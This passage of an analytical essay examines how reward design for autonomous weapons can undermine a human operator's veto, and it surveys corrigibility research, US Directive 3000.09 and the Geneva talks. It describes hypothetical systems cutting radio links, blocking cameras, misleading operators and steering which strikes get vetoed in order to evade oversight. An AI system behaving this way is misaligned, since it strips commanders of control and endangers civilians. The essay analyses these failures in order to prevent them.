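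The loss of the database had a more direct effect. In May 2026 the commander of the Iran campaign said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the database could have helped. Even a working count depends on who decides which deaths to include. The total of 153 left out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). If officers' careers depended on a low total, they could lower it by investigating fewer reports.

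### How much the rewards explain

Of these changes, only Colombia's in 2007 and 2019 clearly altered a reward, and they did so in opposite directions. McChrystal's directive changed the rules, and officers enforced it partly through fear of trouble. The main measures in the Pentagon's plan were policies, staff, training and data, and none gave a bonus to commanders who harmed fewer civilians. The best-measured improvement, the halving of NATO's casualty rate per incident, therefore happened without a new reward for restraint. This suggests that soldiers can become more careful when their commanders insist on it, but it doesn't show whether a medal would have helped further.

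The Colombian record does not show whether the 2007 ranking had a large effect, a small one or none. Ukraine's bonus for captured soldiers rewards restraint more directly, but the number of prisoners also depends on how willing Russian soldiers are to surrender and whether anyone can reach them.

An army could learn more by introducing a new ranking in a randomly chosen half of its brigades six months before the rest. All the brigades would have to follow the same rules and face the same risk of prosecution. Outside investigators would have to count the unlawful deaths, because the reward might distort the brigades' own reports. Developers of targeting software can run a better-controlled version of this experiment in simulation by training two copies of a system that differ only in the reward for holding fire.

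## Other ways to protect the veto: constraints, neutral payoffs and separate checking

A bonus for holding fire puts restraint and killing into the same score, so a large enough gain from one can still offset a loss in the other. Designers can instead take the human veto out of the score, or remove the system's means of interfering with the veto. Armies can also have people who gain nothing from strikes check them.

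### Limits instead of penalties

In a constrained decision problem, a system looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping some expected cost below a fixed limit. Eitan Altman set out the standard theory in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). For a weapon, the problem might be:

maximise expected lawful kills, provided that expected unlawful strikes ≤ limit

Many training methods enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty, which rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Designers choose how much harm to accept, and training adjusts the penalty to hold harm to that level. If the reward for kills is doubled and the system is retrained, the penalty rises too, whereas a fixed penalty would count only half as much relative to the reward.

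However, a limit of this kind applies only to the average. Suppose a system sees 100 clear figures, each 99 per cent likely to be a lawful target, and 20 unclear ones, each 60 per cent likely. Its designers allow up to 5 per cent of its strikes to be unlawful. Striking all the clear figures produces one unlawful strike on average, so the system can also strike 11 of the unclear ones and stay within the limit. On average, about 5.4 of its 111 strikes, or 4.9 per cent, are then unlawful. Each of those 11 people had a 40 per cent chance of being protected. If the recogniser improved until it was certain about the clear figures, the same limit would allow 14 such strikes.

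A 5 per cent limit applied to each strike separately would rule out strikes on all 20 unclear figures. This is closer to the law of war, which forbids attacking a protected person no matter how many lawful strikes the weapon has made that day.

Because the system cannot identify unlawful strikes with certainty, designers have to ban something that software can check, such as striking outside a given area or when the estimated probability that the strike is lawful falls below a set level. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), describes a separate program, a "shield", that checks each action and blocks forbidden ones, however large the reward. But a shield that relies on confidence figures from the system will repeat the system's mistakes. An 85 per cent threshold would not have stopped the Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence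 but was right only 25 per cent of the time.

Designers can protect the veto by banning any strike that a person has not approved. In the earlier example of 20 targets and six vetoes, a system that may strike unless someone objects can raise its total from 14 strikes to 20 by cutting the radio link. If the system needs approval for each strike, cutting the link reduces its total from 14 to zero. Under this rule, Tucker Hamilton's imaginary drone would have had no reason to destroy the communication tower, but it could still have gained by misleading the operator.

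*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward can satisfy its criteria for accepting correction, so it proposes several scores in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes first, then keeping the off switch within their reach, and the task comes last. In principle, no number of kills could then make up for disobeying or blocking a veto. Engineers would still have to train a system that follows this order.

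### Paying for a veto

Another approach is to make the system indifferent to a veto by giving it the points it would otherwise have expected to earn. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, called utility indifference, in 2010, and Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong analysed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). With 20 targets, 10 points per kill and an operator who vetoes six strikes, the totals depend on the compensation:

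| Points for each accepted veto | System obeys six vetoes | System ignores them | System provokes 20 vetoes and obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 200 | 0 |
| 8 | 188 | 200 | 160 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 12 | 212 | 200 | 240 |

At 10 points, the system has no reason to resist a veto or to seek one. At 12, it scores best by seeking them.

The right reward for accepting a veto also varies from strike to strike. If a successful shot earns 10 points, one with a 60 per cent chance of succeeding is worth 6, so a flat 10 points for every veto would encourage the system to propose poor shots that are likely to be vetoed. Designers could base the reward on the system's own estimate of its chances, but the system would gain by exaggerating them. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Rubi Hudson proposes eliciting a prediction of what the agent would earn if it could prevent a correction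 without losing any reward, and using that prediction to set its reward when it accepts a correction. Designers would have to reward the accuracy of the prediction separately from its size.

Soares and his colleagues found further problems with their formula, which has the agent maximise the reward it expects in cases where nobody intervenes. The agent therefore has no reason to keep the veto working, and would not put effort into repairing a broken radio link. It can also gain by influencing which cases people interrupt, a behaviour the researchers call "managing the news".

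Suppose half of a system's targets are easy and worth 10 points on average, and the other half are difficult and worth 4. For each veto, the system receives the average value of the strikes that went ahead. If the operator vetoes at random, that average is 7, so the system receives 7 points per veto. If the system could get the operator to veto all the difficult strikes, the average would rise to 10, and the system would receive an average of 10 points per target, whether the target was struck or vetoed.

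Full compensation also prevents the system from learning from a veto. If training rewards every kill, a system gets as much reward for proposing a civilian as a target and accepting the refusal as it does for killing a soldier. Designers would have to teach it to distinguish civilians from soldiers some other way, for example with labelled cases.

### Interruptions during training

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, examines how interruptions affect what a system learns. In its example, a warehouse robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. Because these interruptions reduce the reward it gets from working outside, the robot may learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

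A drone could learn to avoid its operator in the same way. Suppose each target in a supervised sector is worth 10 points, but the operator vetoes three strikes in ten. In another sector, nobody can veto strikes and each target is worth 8. Sarsa, a common learning method, values each sector by what the drone actually does there, so it would value a supervised target at 7 and favour the unsupervised sector. Q-learning values each sector by the best action available there, so a supervised target would still be worth 10 and the drone would stay in the supervised sector. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change can make Sarsa safely interruptible too.

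Engineers can lose this protection if they record a vetoed strike in the training log as a strike that earned nothing, because Q-learning will then also learn a value of 7. They should record that the system held fire. Even then, the system will plan as if nobody will interrupt it, and it will not learn from repeated refusals that its targets are bad.

More recent work deals with agents that can anticipate a shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes training an agent to prefer one course of action to another only if both last equally long. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probability of an early shutdown when choosing what to do, so it would not give up anything to prevent one. This would protect a commander's power to end a mission. It would do less to protect a veto on a single strike, because the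 mission usually lasts just as long whether or not the strike is vetoed.

### Removing the opportunity

Designers can also stop a weapon from learning in the field, so that successful strikes don't change its software and it flies with the version that testers examined. But it then cannot adapt when the enemy changes camouflage, and the weapon's makers will want to retrain it. If they do so with footage from successful strikes, the score will influence the next version. Someone can still examine each fixed version before units receive it.

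The radio, the approval controls and the log of vetoes can run on hardware that the targeting software cannot change. To keep the software's labels and confidence figures from misleading the operator, designers could show the original sensor image next to the label and calculate confidence with a second program not trained on approvals.

Training can also remove the reward for long plans against oversight. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored each action on its immediate result and on an overseer's judgement of whether it was a good step, without crediting it for later rewards. In one simulation, a program was supposed to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ended the session once the box was in. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more, but with MONA it did the task as intended.

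Blocking the camera is similar to cutting an operator's video feed, but the experiment took place in a very simple world. The method also depends on the overseer's judgement, since a commander who approved of whatever raised the kill count would train the same fault back into the system.

### Separate people and separate records

Canice Prendergast's rule against paying for results when the same person diagnoses a problem and cures it also applies to targeting. An army can follow it by having different bodies nominate targets, approve strikes and assess the results. For example, a unit that earns equipment for kills might nominate targets but would not decide whether the dead were lawful targets.

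Separate offices help only if their checks are independent. Suppose the approvers and the assessors each catch 80 per cent of bad cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 per cent of bad cases get past both, but if they rely on the same faulty file, up to 20 per cent do. Several checks of an old entry can all fail, as when officials repeatedly revalidated the school in Minab as a military target. An assessor should ideally start from the original images, without seeing the software's label or the approver's decision.

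The checkers also need superiors who do not benefit from a high count. Colombia's army had an Inspection General, but the peace tribunal's November ruling covered misconduct in that office too. An office outside the operational chain of command would be harder to pressure, though a government can still abolish or shrink it, as when the Pentagon cut much of its civilian-protection staff.

Random audits can make separate assessment practical. If a unit makes 100 strikes a month and five are unlawful, auditors who examine ten at random have about a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one unlawful strike. If the pattern continues for a year, they are almost certain to pick one. They may still fail to recognise that it was unlawful if they have only a video.

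The auditors have to choose from all the strikes, including those the unit would prefer to leave out. Ukraine's reviewers see only the footage that units send them. An independent auditor could start from depot records of the drones each unit received, or from flight logs that the aircraft record automatically, and ask for the footage of each flight. Hospital records and satellite images can then help check the unit's account. A unit could influence some of these sources, but making them all agree with a false report would be harder.

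### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Its 2023 provisions may therefore have changed.

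Under that text, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. They must verify that the design and planned use, including the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and its data sources.

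A reviewer could use any of these provisions to ask to see a weapon's reward function. But the directive does not require developers to disclose it or testers to examine what it encourages, so a weapon could pass the review on its test results alone. The directive also specifies that keeping risk acceptably low does not mean "never engaging targets", so a system that always abstained would not satisfy it.

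Much of the software in the earlier examples would not need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, from this review, although they still need testing and a legal review. But training could have rewarded such a weapon for winning its operator's approval. The directive covers only weapons, so it probably excludes many decision-support tools.

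An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that they fall outside the original approval. The directive does not specify whether retraining the system with a different reward counts as such a change if most of the code stays the same. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon discloses little about which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders cannot easily learn how reviewers interpret the requirement.

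An update could require a simple test of whether a system responds to the veto itself. Testers would run the same simulated missions with a strict operator and a lenient one. If the system showed the strict operator higher confidence about identical targets, or flew where that operator's signal was weak, the testers would have reason to examine its training.

It is unclear whether an update will move in that direction. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Senator Ruben Gallego worried more about the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He sent the defence secretary six questions about friendly fire, enemy manipulation and civilian harm, but none about training objectives (Gallego, 2026). In the same month, a Senate committee backed rules that emphasise human judgment while urging the Pentagon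 to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Weapons reviews and the Geneva talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

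The reward function bears on this question because it influences how a weapon will behave in situations nobody tested. A weapon rewarded for kills in training might perform well on a range full of tanks and badly in a town. But Article 36 prescribes no review method, and states don't have to publish their reviews. A lawyer may ask what the training rewarded, or may instead rely on a report of how often the weapon hit the right target.

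On 21 November 2026, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. An expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the group will write a text in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only at the end whether it should be binding.

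The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it lacked a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

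The decision creates no duty to disclose or test training objectives, though the drafters could still add one. They would also have to decide which systems the duty covered. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A rule limited to such weapons would not cover a decision-support tool that had learned to win approvals.

### When the enemy accepts no limits

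An army whose enemy accepts no such limits may see these protections as too great a disadvantage. If Ukrainian drones had to wait for approval over a jammed radio link, they might lose targets that a drone like Russia's V2U, which reportedly needs no operator, would hit. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders saw even the directive's review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to autonomous systems, partly because the review's scope and purpose were unclear.

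Several of the safeguards do not slow a strike. Compensation for vetoes affects only training, and auditors work after the strike. Separate assessment requires staff and money, but a pilot does not have to wait for it.

Limits on individual strikes do reduce the number of lawful targets hit. In the earlier example, the system hit about 105.6 lawful targets with an average limit and would hit 99 with a limit on each strike. The army would lose about 6 per cent of its lawful hits and avoid about 80 per cent of its unlawful strikes. With fewer clear targets and more doubtful ones, it would lose a much larger share of its lawful hits. An enemy could also exploit the limits by hiding among civilians or pretending to surrender.

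Weapons with looser constraints also have military drawbacks, since they may hit friendly troops or waste munitions. Gallego warns that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, and that the host country might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. In any case, the legal ban on attacking civilians still applies when the enemy ignores it.

The objection is most persuasive where an enemy can jam the link or attack faster than a person can respond. The directive already makes some allowance for this. It does not require senior review for supervised weapons that engage missiles, drones and other equipment to defend crewed bases and vehicles during sudden or massed attacks. For an attack on tanks beyond radio range, a commander could approve a type of target within a small area for a short time before launch. Approving attacks on people this way would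 be much riskier, because a soldier can surrender after the commander has given approval and the link has gone.
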